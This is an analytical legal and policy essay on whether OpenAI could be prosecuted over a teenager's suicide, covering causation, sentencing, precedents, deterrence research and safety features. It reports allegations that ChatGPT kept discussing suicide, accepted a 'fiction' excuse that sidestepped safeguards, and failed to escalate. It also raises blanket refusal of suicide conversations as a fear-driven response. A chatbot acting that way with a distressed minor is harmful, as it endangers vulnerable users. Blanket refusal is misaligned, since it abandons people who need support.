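On the dates the Raines allege, the breach was arguably gross by 24 March, when Adam reported a second suicide attempt. OpenAI then had 18 days to act, far longer than if the danger had become obvious only minutes before his death. But the prosecutor would have to identify a step that would have prevented his death. If Adam had not acted on 100 referrals, jurors would struggle to be sure that another would have saved him. A human reviewer might have contacted the police or his parents, but nobody knows how quickly, or what would have happened next.

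The message of 27 March is better evidence. Adam wrote that he wanted someone to stop him, so he had apparently not firmly decided to die. If ChatGPT had encouraged him to let his family find out, his parents, who lived in the same house, might have got him help. He had also told ChatGPT that he planned to wait until August. The prosecutor could argue that its replies on the last night at least hastened his death, which is enough to establish causation.

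The defence would answer that someone who had made four attempts in two weeks might not have waited until August. Adam had also told ChatGPT that he had tried to let his mother see an injury and that she had not noticed, so even if he had hidden nothing, he might not have received help in time. His age should prevent his own decision from breaking the chain of causation. The jury's most likely doubt would be whether he would have lived beyond 11 April if ChatGPT had replied differently.

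An independent psychiatrist would therefore have to read Adam's medical records and all his conversations with ChatGPT, including the parts that neither side has quoted. The prosecutor would have a narrow case for charging OpenAI if the psychiatrist thought that ChatGPT's replies had clearly changed what Adam did, but should not bring the charge if the psychiatrist could say only that they might have.

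### The public interest

English prosecutors consider the public interest only after deciding that the evidence makes a conviction more likely than not. If the evidence clearly passes that test, the Crown Prosecution Service says it will usually be right to charge corporate manslaughter, because the offence is inherently serious. Its guidance also favours charging the company when the evidence points to a general management failure rather than the fault of identifiable individuals. The allegations against OpenAI fit that description well. Adam's age and the effect of his death on his family would also favour a prosecution.

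The factors against prosecution are that the case would be expensive, most of the evidence would be abroad, and the Raines are already asking a civil court for damages and an order requiring better safeguards. OpenAI has introduced parental controls since they sued, though the family calls these cosmetic and cites a reporter who got around them within minutes. Even if the controls work well, they were introduced after Adam's death and are a better argument for a lower sentence than for not prosecuting. If the psychiatric evidence were strong enough, the public interest would probably favour a charge.

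### Involuntary manslaughter in California

A Californian charge doesn't require changing the location of the facts, since Adam died in California and OpenAI has its headquarters there. The prosecutor should base the charge on OpenAI's act of supplying ChatGPT to Adam, to avoid having to prove a separate duty of care. The flags should be used as evidence that it was dangerous to keep supplying it.

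The difficulty is finding an employee who was criminally negligent. Altman allegedly refused to allow more time for testing, but in their account of the launch, the Raines do not identify a specific warning to him about suicidal users. The people who wrote the Model Spec told ChatGPT to continue conversations about suicide, but also to encourage users to seek support. Nobody has alleged that a particular reviewer read Adam's messages and ignored them.

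The Raines allege that executives knew GPT-4o's emotional features would endanger minors. Proof of this would be very damaging, but the allegation is a general conclusion, and a prosecutor would need the document or meeting that supports it. The Raines are also suing ten employees whose names they do not yet know. They can pursue the company in the meantime, whereas a California prosecutor might have to prove that one of those people was criminally negligent. The prosecutor could try to combine what different employees knew, but a court might reject that theory, as the highest court in Massachusetts did in the *Life Care Centers* case. On the specific facts alleged so far, a jury could not be sure that any one person was guilty.

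The evidence on causation would be much the same as in England. The facts differ from those in *Commonwealth v. Carter*, where Michelle Carter told Conrad Roy to resume an attempt that he had abandoned. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's last reply treated Adam's wish to die as understandable but also asked him to talk before doing "anything final". A jury might find that reply appalling and still not be sure that it caused his death. OpenAI would also ask the judge to stop the prosecutor from treating its chatbot's words as the crime.

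A California district attorney has wide discretion over whether to bring charges. Adam's age would be a strong reason to prosecute, but a maximum fine of $10,000 would be little to gain from such a difficult case. On this evidence, the district attorney should keep investigating, starting with who was responsible for the flagged messages.

### Changing one fact at a time

If Adam had been a competent adult, English law would probably treat his death as the result of his own free decision under the *Kennedy* rule. The prosecutor could argue that repeated attempts showed he was too vulnerable to choose freely, but without psychiatric evidence about him, the narrow case for a charge would fail. The *Kennedy* rule would not apply in California, but the case would still lack a negligent employee.

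If OpenAI's software had scanned every message and flagged none, the English case would also become too weak. ChatGPT's replies described some of Adam's messages as suicidal, so the prosecutor could ask why separate safety software missed them all. But a detector failure that nobody noticed suggests ordinary carelessness more than a gross breach. The conclusion would be different if OpenAI had known the detector did not work, or had chosen not to monitor conversations at all.

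Written proof that a senior manager had rejected a safeguard would make the biggest difference. For example, in January 2025 the safety team might have proposed sending every account with repeated high-confidence flags and a user under 18 to a human reviewer, and the manager might have rejected the idea by email because it would reduce the time teenagers spent on ChatGPT. A California prosecutor would then have an identifiable employee who knew about the danger and acted for the company's benefit. In England, the email would make a gross breach much easier to prove. It would also give the jury a specific safeguard to consider when deciding whether Adam would have lived, though it would not prove that the safeguard would have saved him. An email rejecting the proposal because it would wrongly flag thousands of teenagers would be much less damaging.

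The parties already dispute part of the fiction defence. OpenAI says that Adam tried to get around its safeguards. The Raines say that ChatGPT first suggested he might be asking for a piece of writing, and that it accepted this explanation after initially resisting. Even if Adam had thought of the excuse himself and used it before every dangerous answer, he had also told ChatGPT openly about four suicide attempts. A careful developer would not want its chatbot to stop taking those messages into account as soon as the user mentioned a character. The excuse would weaken the case in England but probably would not change the decision, unless he had only ever discussed suicide as fiction.

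| Facts | Decision in England | Decision in California | Does the change alter the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the Raines allege | Charge only with strong psychiatric evidence on causation | Do not charge yet; no negligent employee identified | – |
| Adam was a competent adult | Do not charge; his own decision probably breaks the chain of causation | Do not charge | Yes, in England |
| The software flagged no messages | Do not charge, unless OpenAI knew its monitoring did not work | Do not charge | Yes, in England |
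| A senior manager rejected a relevant safeguard in writing | Stronger case on breach, but psychiatric evidence still essential | Charge if psychiatric evidence on causation is strong | Yes, in California |
| Adam claimed to be writing fiction | Weaker case, but same decision if he also disclosed his attempts | Do not charge | No |

Factual causation is the weakest element under the 2007 Act, because jurors would have to be sure that a boy who had been suicidal for years would not have died when he did without the company's breach. In California, causation is also doubtful, but the weakest element is criminal negligence by an identifiable employee.

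## What a conviction would cost an AI developer

If an English jury found the developer in the rushed launch guilty of corporate manslaughter, the judge could impose an unlimited fine, order the company to correct its failings and make it publicise the conviction. A very large developer could probably afford the fine easily, but losing customers, government contracts and investors might cost it much more.

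### How an English judge would set the fine

Judges in England and Wales must follow the Sentencing Council's guideline on corporate manslaughter unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. The judge first places the offence in category A or the less serious category B, based on how foreseeable serious injury was, how far the company fell below the proper standard, how common such breaches were at the company, and how many people died or were at high risk. The rushed launch would probably be in category A, because the head of safety had objected in writing and thousands of other distressed users faced the same danger. The company could argue for category B if it had tested its earlier models properly.

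The company's annual turnover then determines the starting point and the usual range.

| Annual turnover | Category A starting point | Category A range | Category B starting point | Category B range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £2 million | £450,000 | £270,000–£800,000 | £300,000 | £180,000–£540,000 |
| £2–10 million | £800,000 | £540,000–£2.8 million | £540,000 | £350,000–£2 million |
| £10–50 million | £3 million | £1.8–7.5 million | £2 million | £1.2–5 million |
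| Over £50 million | £7.5 million | £4.8–20 million | £5 million | £3–12.5 million |

For a developer with an annual turnover of £10 billion, a fine of £7.5 million would be less than seven hours' revenue. The first company convicted under the 2007 Act, a small geotechnical firm, was fined £385,000, or 116 per cent of its annual turnover, according to New Law Journal's *Death knell for companies?* (2011).

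The Sentencing Council tried to deal with this problem in amendments that took effect on 1 June 2025. If a company's turnover "very greatly exceeds" £50 million, judges should now consider fines outside the range for large companies. But the Council's *Miscellaneous amendments* sets no threshold for a very large organisation and rules out a mathematical formula. A fine of £7.5 million is about 15 per cent of turnover for a company just over the £50 million line, but a judge may not simply apply the same percentage to a company with a turnover of £10 billion and fine it £1.5 billion.

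Respondents to the Council's consultation disagreed about where the judge should start instead. The Environment Agency, a regulator, quoted a 2021 Court of Appeal ruling that the figures for large companies do not apply to very large ones, while the Health and Safety Lawyers' Association wanted judges to start from those figures and adjust them. Pinsent Masons' *‘Very large organisations’ face higher fines under Sentencing Council guidance* concludes that the starting point remains unclear. In *R v Thames Water* (2015), an environmental case, the Court of Appeal said that the worst deliberate offences could justify a fine equal to a year's pre-tax profit, even if that exceeded £100 million. A huge fine is therefore legally possible, although the rushed launch was careless rather than intended to cause harm.

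In February 2026, a corporate manslaughter trial that lawyers expected to be the first of a very large organisation ended on its third day. Two pest control contractors had died in an alley beside a factory after nitrogen leaked from fallen ducting. Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges against the gas supplier and its co-defendant in return for guilty pleas to health and safety offences (Crown Office Chambers' *Double fatality corporate manslaughter trial of a VLO* (2026)).

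After choosing a starting point, the judge adjusts the fine for the facts of the case. The judge can increase it if the company cut costs at the expense of safety or exploited vulnerable victims, and reduce it if the company had a clean record, cooperated or fixed the problem promptly. The judge can also reduce it for outside events that contributed to the death, but usually not for the victim's own actions. That restriction makes sense when a worker was careless near a machine, but a developer could argue that a suicide is different, especially if the user was already suicidal.

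The judge then considers the company's finances more broadly. A low profit margin can reduce the fine, so a developer that was losing money could ask for leniency. If it held billions of pounds from investors, though, it would struggle to show that it could not pay. The judge should normally add any measurable profit from the offence, which could include what the developer earned by launching six weeks early. The judge can reduce the fine if it might harm staff or customers, but not because it would harm shareholders. An early guilty plea can then reduce the fine by up to a third, from £20 million to about £13.3 million.

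When setting a fine, the court normally considers only the convicted company's finances, unless the prosecutor shows that a linked company's money is available. Charging a small British subsidiary could therefore lead to a much smaller fine than charging the company that ran the chatbot.

### Orders to publicise and correct the failure

Judges should ordinarily make a publicity order after a conviction for corporate manslaughter. A developer might have to publish the conviction, the main facts and the fine on its website and make sure its shareholders know about them. The judge can also require the company to keep its own comments clearly separate from the announcement.

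A remedial order requires the company to correct the failings that led to the death. The prosecutor must apply for it, and its terms must be specific enough to enforce. "Make the chatbot safe" would be too vague, but a judge could require the company to have a person read every high-confidence suicide alert within an hour. By the time of the trial, probably years after the death, the developer might have withdrawn the model. An order about who reads testers' reports would therefore be more useful than one about a single version of a chatbot.

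### What Pacific Gas and Electric paid for 84 deaths

American homicide fines can be much smaller. When Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) pleaded guilty over the 2018 Camp Fire, California law limited the fine to $10,000 for each of the 84 manslaughter counts. The court also fined the company $50,000 for starting the fire unlawfully. Additional fees raised the fines and court costs to $3,486,950, and PG&E paid another $500,000 towards the investigation, according to Piedmont Exedra's *PG&E sentenced to maximum $4M penalty in Camp Fire*. The total comes to about $47,500 for each death. The judge said a person would probably have received 90 years in prison (Fortune's *PG&E dodges 90 years in jail for fire because it’s not a person* (2020)).

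The criminal fine was tiny beside PG&E's other debts, which included the $25.5 billion it had agreed to pay to settle claims by victims, insurers and government agencies over the Camp Fire and other fires. Its shares rose by as much as 21 per cent before the market opened on the day the plea became public. Claims Journal (2020) notes that PG&E had reached a deal with California's governor over its bankruptcy a few days earlier, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the conviction.

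The same limit would apply to a developer convicted over one death in California. Florida's alternative maximum is double the company's gain, which could be much higher if an early launch brought six weeks of extra profit. The prosecutor would have to prove how much of that profit came from the offence.

### Probation and outside monitors

An American court can also put a company on probation, requiring it to obey the court's conditions for a fixed period. The court may appoint a monitor, an outsider who inspects the company and reports on whether it is complying. At an AI developer, the monitor could check how long suicide alerts wait for review and whether managers finish safety tests before a launch.

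PG&E was already on probation when the Camp Fire started. A jury had convicted it of six federal crimes in 2016 after a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno (Claims Journal's *PG&E's Criminal Probation to End Amid Ongoing Safety Worries* (2022)). Judge William Alsup, who supervised the company for five years, wrote, "I must acknowledge failure" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022)). During the probation, PG&E started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people.

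Alsup's account also describes a safeguard that worked for a time. After he urged PG&E to switch off dangerous power lines before windstorms, it began doing so. In 2019, despite severe storms, none of its local distribution lines started a fire. Customers complained about losing power, and PG&E relaxed its criteria for shutoffs. In 2020 a tree fell on a line that was still live, and the resulting fire killed four people. A developer could face similar pressure if users complained that a crisis safeguard kept interrupting their conversations.

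The probation had some success. According to Courthouse News, a federal prosecutor told Alsup that the monitor had found substantial improvements in gas safety, the subject of the original convictions, and some progress on wildfires. But the judge could not easily extend the probation beyond five years, though he believed PG&E needed at least seven more to clear its backlog of dangerous trees.

### Why prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud

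Prosecutors may choose a charge other than homicide. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about changes to the flight-control software.

Prosecutors could prove that charge without showing that the deception had killed anyone. The question arose only when relatives claimed the rights federal law gives crime victims. In 2022 a judge ruled that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the families, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. A developer that lied to officials about its safety tests could face a similar charge, and prosecutors would not need to prove why a user died. But developers have fewer occasions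 to deceive a regulator, because chatbots, unlike passenger aircraft, generally do not need a regulator's approval before people can use them.

Boeing avoided a trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge, put the case on hold, and drop the charge if the company meets certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million into a fund for the families (Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe*). Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor because they thought the misconduct was limited to particular individuals (PubKGroup).

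In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate fraud-prevention programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the two sides made a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors promised to drop the pending charge. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) doubled the total criminal penalty to $487.2 million, including the $243.6 million already paid. Boeing also had to pay the families another $444.5 million and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Boeing could not claim a tax deduction or reimbursement for the new penalty.

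O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The families appealed, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the victims' rights law did not let it review whether the dismissal was in the public interest (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

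Across both agreements, Boeing committed to pay or invest about $3.7 billion, of which only 13 per cent was the criminal penalty. An American developer might therefore accept an expensive settlement to avoid a conviction. English prosecutors could not offer a deferred prosecution agreement for corporate manslaughter, because the law allows such agreements only for certain economic crimes. Those agreements also require a judge's approval.

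### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A company that cares only about money will buy a safeguard if it costs less than the reduction it brings in the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the probability of conviction multiplied by everything the company would lose if convicted. In symbols, the safeguard is worth buying if:

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

C is the safeguard's annual cost, and L is the total loss from a conviction. The probability that one year's conduct eventually leads to a conviction is p₀ without the safeguard and p₁ with it.

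Suppose the developer could employ 100 people to review the most serious suicide alerts, at a cost of £60,000 each including overheads, or £6 million a year in total. If each alert took five minutes, they could review about 48,000 a week. Suppose also that these reviews would reduce the probability of conviction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Both probabilities are illustrative, because no court has convicted an AI developer of homicide.

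If the only loss were a £20 million fine, the company would be spending £6 million to cut its expected penalty from £400,000 to £200,000. Even a safeguard that removed all risk of conviction would save only £400,000. The fine could still justify a cheaper measure, such as spending £100,000 to make crisis referrals more reliable, if that reduced the risk by the same amount.

A conviction could also lose the company government work. Michigan Public (2021) reported that a conviction would prevent Boeing from getting future government contracts. Air Data News' *Boeing settles with US to avoid criminal trial over 737 MAX crashes* reported only that a conviction could jeopardise them, which is closer to the law because American agencies have some discretion. In the UK, corporate manslaughter is a mandatory ground for excluding a supplier, but a company can avoid exclusion by showing that the problem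 is unlikely to happen again.

Suppose a conviction would lose the developer £80 million in profit on government contracts and £400 million because other customers left. Suppose it also planned to sell £20 billion of new shares. If the conviction reduced the share price by 5 per cent, the company would raise £1 billion less. Part of that fall would reflect the lost customers and contracts, so the table counts only £500 million of the £1 billion to avoid counting the same loss twice.

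| Losses included | Total loss | Annual saving if risk falls from 2% to 1% | Is a £6 million review team worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | £20 million | £200,000 | No |
| Fine and lost contracts | £100 million | £1 million | No |
| Fine, lost contracts and lost customers | £500 million | £5 million | No |
| All of these and a weaker share offering | £1 billion | £10 million | Yes |

The reviewers are worth their cost only when the calculation includes the share offering. Doubling the fine to £40 million would only raise the final saving from £10 million to £10.2 million.

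The most important uncertainty is how much the reviewers would reduce the probability of conviction. With a £1 billion loss, they pay for themselves if they reduce that probability by at least 0.6 percentage points. If they reduced it only from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the saving would be £1 million, and hiring them would be worthwhile only if the company faced a loss of at least £6 billion. The lower probabilities may be more realistic, because prosecutors have convicted few large companies and would find it hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide. If the conviction came five years later and the company discounted future losses at 10 per cent a year, the £10 million saving would also be worth only about £6.2 million today.

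The calculation leaves out some consequences that could make safety spending more attractive. Customers and investors might leave when prosecutors filed charges or even opened an investigation, so the company could lose a great deal without a conviction. Executives might also fear going to prison.

### Civil damages and regulatory fines

Developers already have a stronger financial reason to worry about civil claims than about prosecution. In August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. If a chatbot death led to a suit with a 20 per cent chance of a similar award, the expected cost would be $5.8 million, roughly ten times that of a £20 million fine with a 2 per cent chance of conviction. If the review team prevented half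 of such deaths, three suits a year would justify hiring it even without any threat of prosecution.

Liability is much less certain in a chatbot case than in an air crash, and juries might award less. But OpenAI faces more than 60 suits and has to consider the combined cost of losing or settling them. A developer may be able to insure against damages, whereas English law generally prevents companies from insuring against criminal fines. A conviction could also make civil suits more expensive, because English courts treat it as evidence that the company committed the offence, and many American courts would not let the company dispute the same facts again.

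Regulatory fines vary much more. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act mainly addresses catastrophic risks, so an individual suicide would not ordinarily lead to a fine. Even the maximum for a first violation would have little direct effect on a developer with billions in revenue.

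Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, although it does not cover every kind of chatbot. For the developer with £10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be £1 billion, or 50 times the illustrative criminal fine. Ofcom, the regulator, would have to prove a breach of the Act's safety duties, but not that the breach killed anyone.

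## Whether the threat of prosecution would change spending on safety

A developer deciding how much to spend on safety must already consider civil damages, regulators, its reputation and its customers. Legal scholars disagree about whether the threat of a criminal conviction adds much to these pressures. Research on other industries has found stronger evidence for regular inspections, and for combining several kinds of enforcement, than for punishment alone.

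### Why scholars disagree about prosecuting companies

A company cannot go to prison, so a criminal court mostly punishes it by taking its money, which a civil court can do on weaker evidence. Khanna, in *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation*, finds little reason to think that corporate criminal liability deters much more than civil liability. If the law currently deters too little corporate wrongdoing, Khanna would rely less on prosecuting companies and more on civil claims and the liability of managers.

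Other scholars think criminal law can influence managers in ways that damages cannot. In the rushed launch, the head of product might have earned a bonus for beating a competitor and would not have had to pay the company's fine. In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) argues that civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on managers' behavior. Arlen and Kornhauser argue in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that corporate liability can also deter individuals by expressing society's condemnation. For example, an engineer might be willing to work for a company that had settled a lawsuit, but not for one convicted of manslaughter.

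The reputational damage from a conviction could plausibly matter to AI developers, which compete for a small number of researchers who could easily find other jobs. But a civil suit can damage a company's reputation too. Dozens of families and eight states have already publicly accused OpenAI of contributing to deaths or other harm, so it is hard to know how much more damage a conviction would do. Charging the head of product personally would influence managers more directly than charging the company, as Khanna's preference for managerial liability suggests.

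Arlen (2022), in *Countering Capture*, gives a political reason for keeping corporate criminal liability. Arlen argues that companies can more easily use their influence to weaken enforcement when a country relies entirely on civil penalties. A developer might, for example, persuade legislators to cut a regulator's budget. The argument applies mainly to enforcement by government agencies, because a bereaved family can sue without an agency's help.

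Yet Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, also identified one of the main dangers of corporate liability. A company that looks for wrongdoing by its employees will prevent some of it but also produce evidence of the rest. If the company is liable whether or not it looked, it may decide to look less. In the rushed launch, the tester's report would be some of the prosecutor's best evidence. If the developer had never employed the tester, the chatbot would have been no safer, but the developer might have been harder to convict.

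### What research on punishing companies has found

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) carried out the broadest review of the evidence, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. They found 265 eligible studies of how laws, punishments and regulators affected corporate offending, and calculated 25 average effects, each for a different combination of measure, type of offender and study design. Sixteen of the averages pointed towards less offending. But only four of the 25 were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, and none of those four was for punishment alone.

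Ten estimates from studies that compared companies at a single point in time gave an average correlation of 0.083 between punishment and less offending. Even if that correlation were real, it would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in offending between companies. The two estimates from studies that followed companies over time weakly linked punishment to more offending.

These results do not prove that punishment has no effect. Most of the averages came from fewer than ten studies, and many of the studies could not separate cause from coincidence. Regulators tend to punish the worst companies, which can make punishment look useless or even harmful. But Simpson and colleagues found that the least rigorous studies tended to report stronger deterrent effects, so better research might well find weaker ones.

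A later analysis by some of the same researchers was slightly more encouraging. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) used 80 estimates from 58 studies and found that combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by companies and by individuals. Among single measures, only regulation had a significant effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study. The researchers suggested that consistent inspections, along with some education for the industry, could make a substantial difference.

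Most of this evidence concerns offences very different from a death linked to a chatbot. Companies that fix prices know what they are doing and can weigh the profit against the risk of getting caught. A developer whose crisis referrals fail in long conversations did not choose the fault and may not know about it. Punishment can influence only its earlier decisions about how carefully to test the product and what to do with the results. The reviews therefore do not show how a developer would react to a prosecution, but they give little reason to expect that one conviction would transform the industry.

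### What inspections and publicity achieved in workplaces

The evidence on inspections is better because regulators have sometimes chosen workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not chosen. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, relative to the other group. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 2 to 18 per cent for injury rates and 8 to 51 per cent for costs. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales.

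Workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, but the researchers did not know which others had been in the draw, so they had to find similar workplaces for comparison themselves. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review that shares the study's title, rates the evidence of cause and effect as moderate for this reason.

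The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to choose workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Those chosen had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries in the year they were chosen and the next three, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This comparison probably understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces never had one and about a quarter of the others had one later. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection under the programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. They also calculated that inspectors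 could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where inspections would help most.

Inspecting an AI developer would have some of the same advantages. The inspector could check how long suicide alerts wait for a human reviewer, or whether crisis referrals still appear after several hours of conversation, without waiting for someone to die or proving what caused a death. A correction could also reach hundreds of millions of users at once, whereas a factory inspection mainly protects the people who work there.

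But an inspector can recognize a missing guard on a machine, while clinicians often disagree about how a chatbot should answer a distressed user. The effect in factories and warehouses is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect at a developer. Researchers could not easily repeat the lottery either, because there are too few large developers to compare one half with the other. They could instead test a safeguard on randomly chosen users, but only with a developer's cooperation and careful ethical review.

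Matthew Johnson, one of the three researchers, separately studied what happens when a regulator publicises a company's violations. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a press release when a penalty exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. This allowed Johnson to compare workplaces near companies with penalties just above the threshold and just below it. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that, after a press release, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations. By Johnson's estimate, one press release prevented as many violations as 210 inspections.

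This result supports the idea that shame can change companies' behaviour, and perhaps supports using publicity orders after a conviction. However, the penalties Johnson studied were much easier to impose than a manslaughter conviction, and the local press might have ignored them without an announcement. Deaths linked to chatbots already receive international coverage, so an announcement might add much less.

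Workplaces also improved only in areas where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity helped workers demand changes, according to the American Economic Association. A developer's engineers and business customers might have similar bargaining power, but a lonely teenager using a free account has almost none. Publicity would probably work best if it gave those engineers and customers specific facts, such as how many suicide alerts went unread.

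### Whether manslaughter laws have made workplaces safer

The most relevant evidence would come from laws that made companies criminally liable for deaths, but nobody has isolated their effect. Roper reports that in Great Britain 0.84 workers per 100,000 died from injuries at work in 2006–07, just before the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 took effect. The rate later settled at about 0.45, but it had been falling since the 1970s, and the economy was moving towards safer office and service jobs. Roper concludes that the Act may have helped to continue the trend, but that this is impossible to prove.

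Phelps, Jansz and colleagues (2025) found that the Act had led to fewer successful prosecutions and lighter punishments than expected. This does not show that the Act deterred no one, since a perfect deterrent would produce no convictions. But companies are less likely to worry about a threat they rarely see carried out.

Small companies have the most reason to fear prosecution. By 2021, 16 of the 29 companies convicted under the Act had gone into liquidation or disappeared from the company register, according to Roper, although some were failing before they were sentenced. Even if the Act led small builders to support their trenches properly, an AI developer that could pay the fine from a few hours' revenue might not react the same way.

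Australia should be a better place to study these laws because its states and territories introduced them at different times. The Australian Capital Territory created an industrial manslaughter offence in 2003, and Queensland followed in 2017. Safety Solutions' *Why industrial manslaughter laws are unlikely to save lives in the workplace* argues that there is little evidence that threatening managers with longer prison sentences changes their behaviour. In another article, Safety Solutions reports that deaths stayed constant in the Capital Territory after its law, and that deaths in Queensland later fell much as they did in places without the offence. These comparisons are evidence against a large effect, but the Capital Territory is so small that a few more or fewer deaths could hide a modest one.

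Official reviews have not established whether industrial manslaughter laws reduce deaths. The NSW Parliament's 2024 research paper *Industrial manslaughter laws* quotes a national safety agency's conclusion that nobody had supplied enough evidence to show why such an offence would do so. Nicholson's *Review to examine the scope and application of the industrial manslaughter provisions* (2024) assessed Queensland's law for the state government, which had not asked whether the law deterred anyone. Only two prosecutions had finished by then. Both followed forklift accidents at businesses with no documented safety procedures, so they offer little guidance on companies with large safety departments.

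The Australian cases also cast doubt on how often these laws punish managers. Neilson (2026) reports in *The problems with Australia’s industrial manslaughter laws* that the mining company Mastermyne was fined A$7 million, but that prosecutors did not charge any of its officers with industrial manslaughter.

The effect of a similar threat on AI developers would be even harder to measure. Employers have to report deaths at work, but nobody routinely records whether a person who died by suicide had been confiding in a chatbot. If coroners recorded this, researchers could at least see whether the number of such deaths changed after a new law or prosecution.

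### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Both companies have added safeguards since families began suing them. The table lists the main changes and some of the events that came shortly before each.

| Date | Change | Earlier pressure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced crisis messages and stricter limits on content for minors | Megan Garcia's lawsuit that week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and future parental controls | A suit by two Texas families days earlier |
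| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | The Raine lawsuit in August; a federal inquiry and Senate hearing in September |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations | More family lawsuits; California's SB 243; a bill in Congress to ban companion chatbots for minors |
| May 2026 | OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact | Florida's criminal investigation in April; civil suits |
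| August 2026 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's civil suit in June; student protests that month |

Some of these changes were substantial. OpenAI's parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the company's reviewers see signs of acute distress. Trusted Contact extended these alerts to adults who sign up and choose someone to be notified, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026). If software detects a possible crisis, a trained team reviews the case and can notify that person without sharing the conversation. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. OpenAI adopted this target without a remedial order, though an English judge might include a similar one in such an order after a conviction.

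ChatGPT for Teens has extra safeguards on subjects such as self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and limits conversations that could encourage teenagers to treat the chatbot as a person or emotional companion. OpenAI launched it a week after student protests across the United States (Maxwell, 2026, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ Amid Lawsuits, Protests*).

Florida announced its criminal investigation in April 2026, so the investigation cannot have caused the four earlier changes. The companies might have feared prosecution before then, but no AI company appears to have been under criminal investigation over a death, and they were already facing lawsuits, regulators and new legislation. They were evidently willing to change their products without a criminal investigation.

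The later changes are much harder to explain. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to connect users in crisis with emergency contacts. It launched Trusted Contact in May, 16 days after Florida announced the criminal investigation. The investigation might have sped up the work, or the company might have launched the feature then anyway. ChatGPT for Teens followed so many lawsuits, protests and inquiries that its date is almost no evidence of which of them mattered.

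Companies also choose when to announce a safeguard, and a developer that has nearly finished one has an obvious reason to publicise it in the week that a family sues. Researchers also have no similar company without these pressures to use for comparison, because every large developer could see what was happening to OpenAI and Character.AI.

Internal records would be much better evidence than launch dates. If OpenAI's board approved more human reviewers after its lawyers warned of criminal liability, the minutes and the budget might show it. They might also show that the company acted because of expected damages, complaints from parents or its own safety research.

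A new feature does not necessarily make a product safe. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its tests found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI describes its protections for young people as industry-leading. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer whose organisation represents families, acknowledged to AFP that newer versions of ChatGPT had more safeguards, but would not call them adequate. If prosecutors rewarded companies for announcing features, companies would probably announce more of them, so prosecutors should look at whether the features work.

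### Refusals, false alarms and lost services

A developer afraid of prosecution could stop its chatbot from talking to anyone who mentions suicide. Suppose that continuing to talk with one group of distressed users would prevent 30 suicides a year and contribute to 10, while ending every conversation would do neither. Continuing to talk would save a net 20 lives a year, but a prosecutor would see only the 10 conversations linked to deaths, because prevented suicides don't lead to criminal cases.

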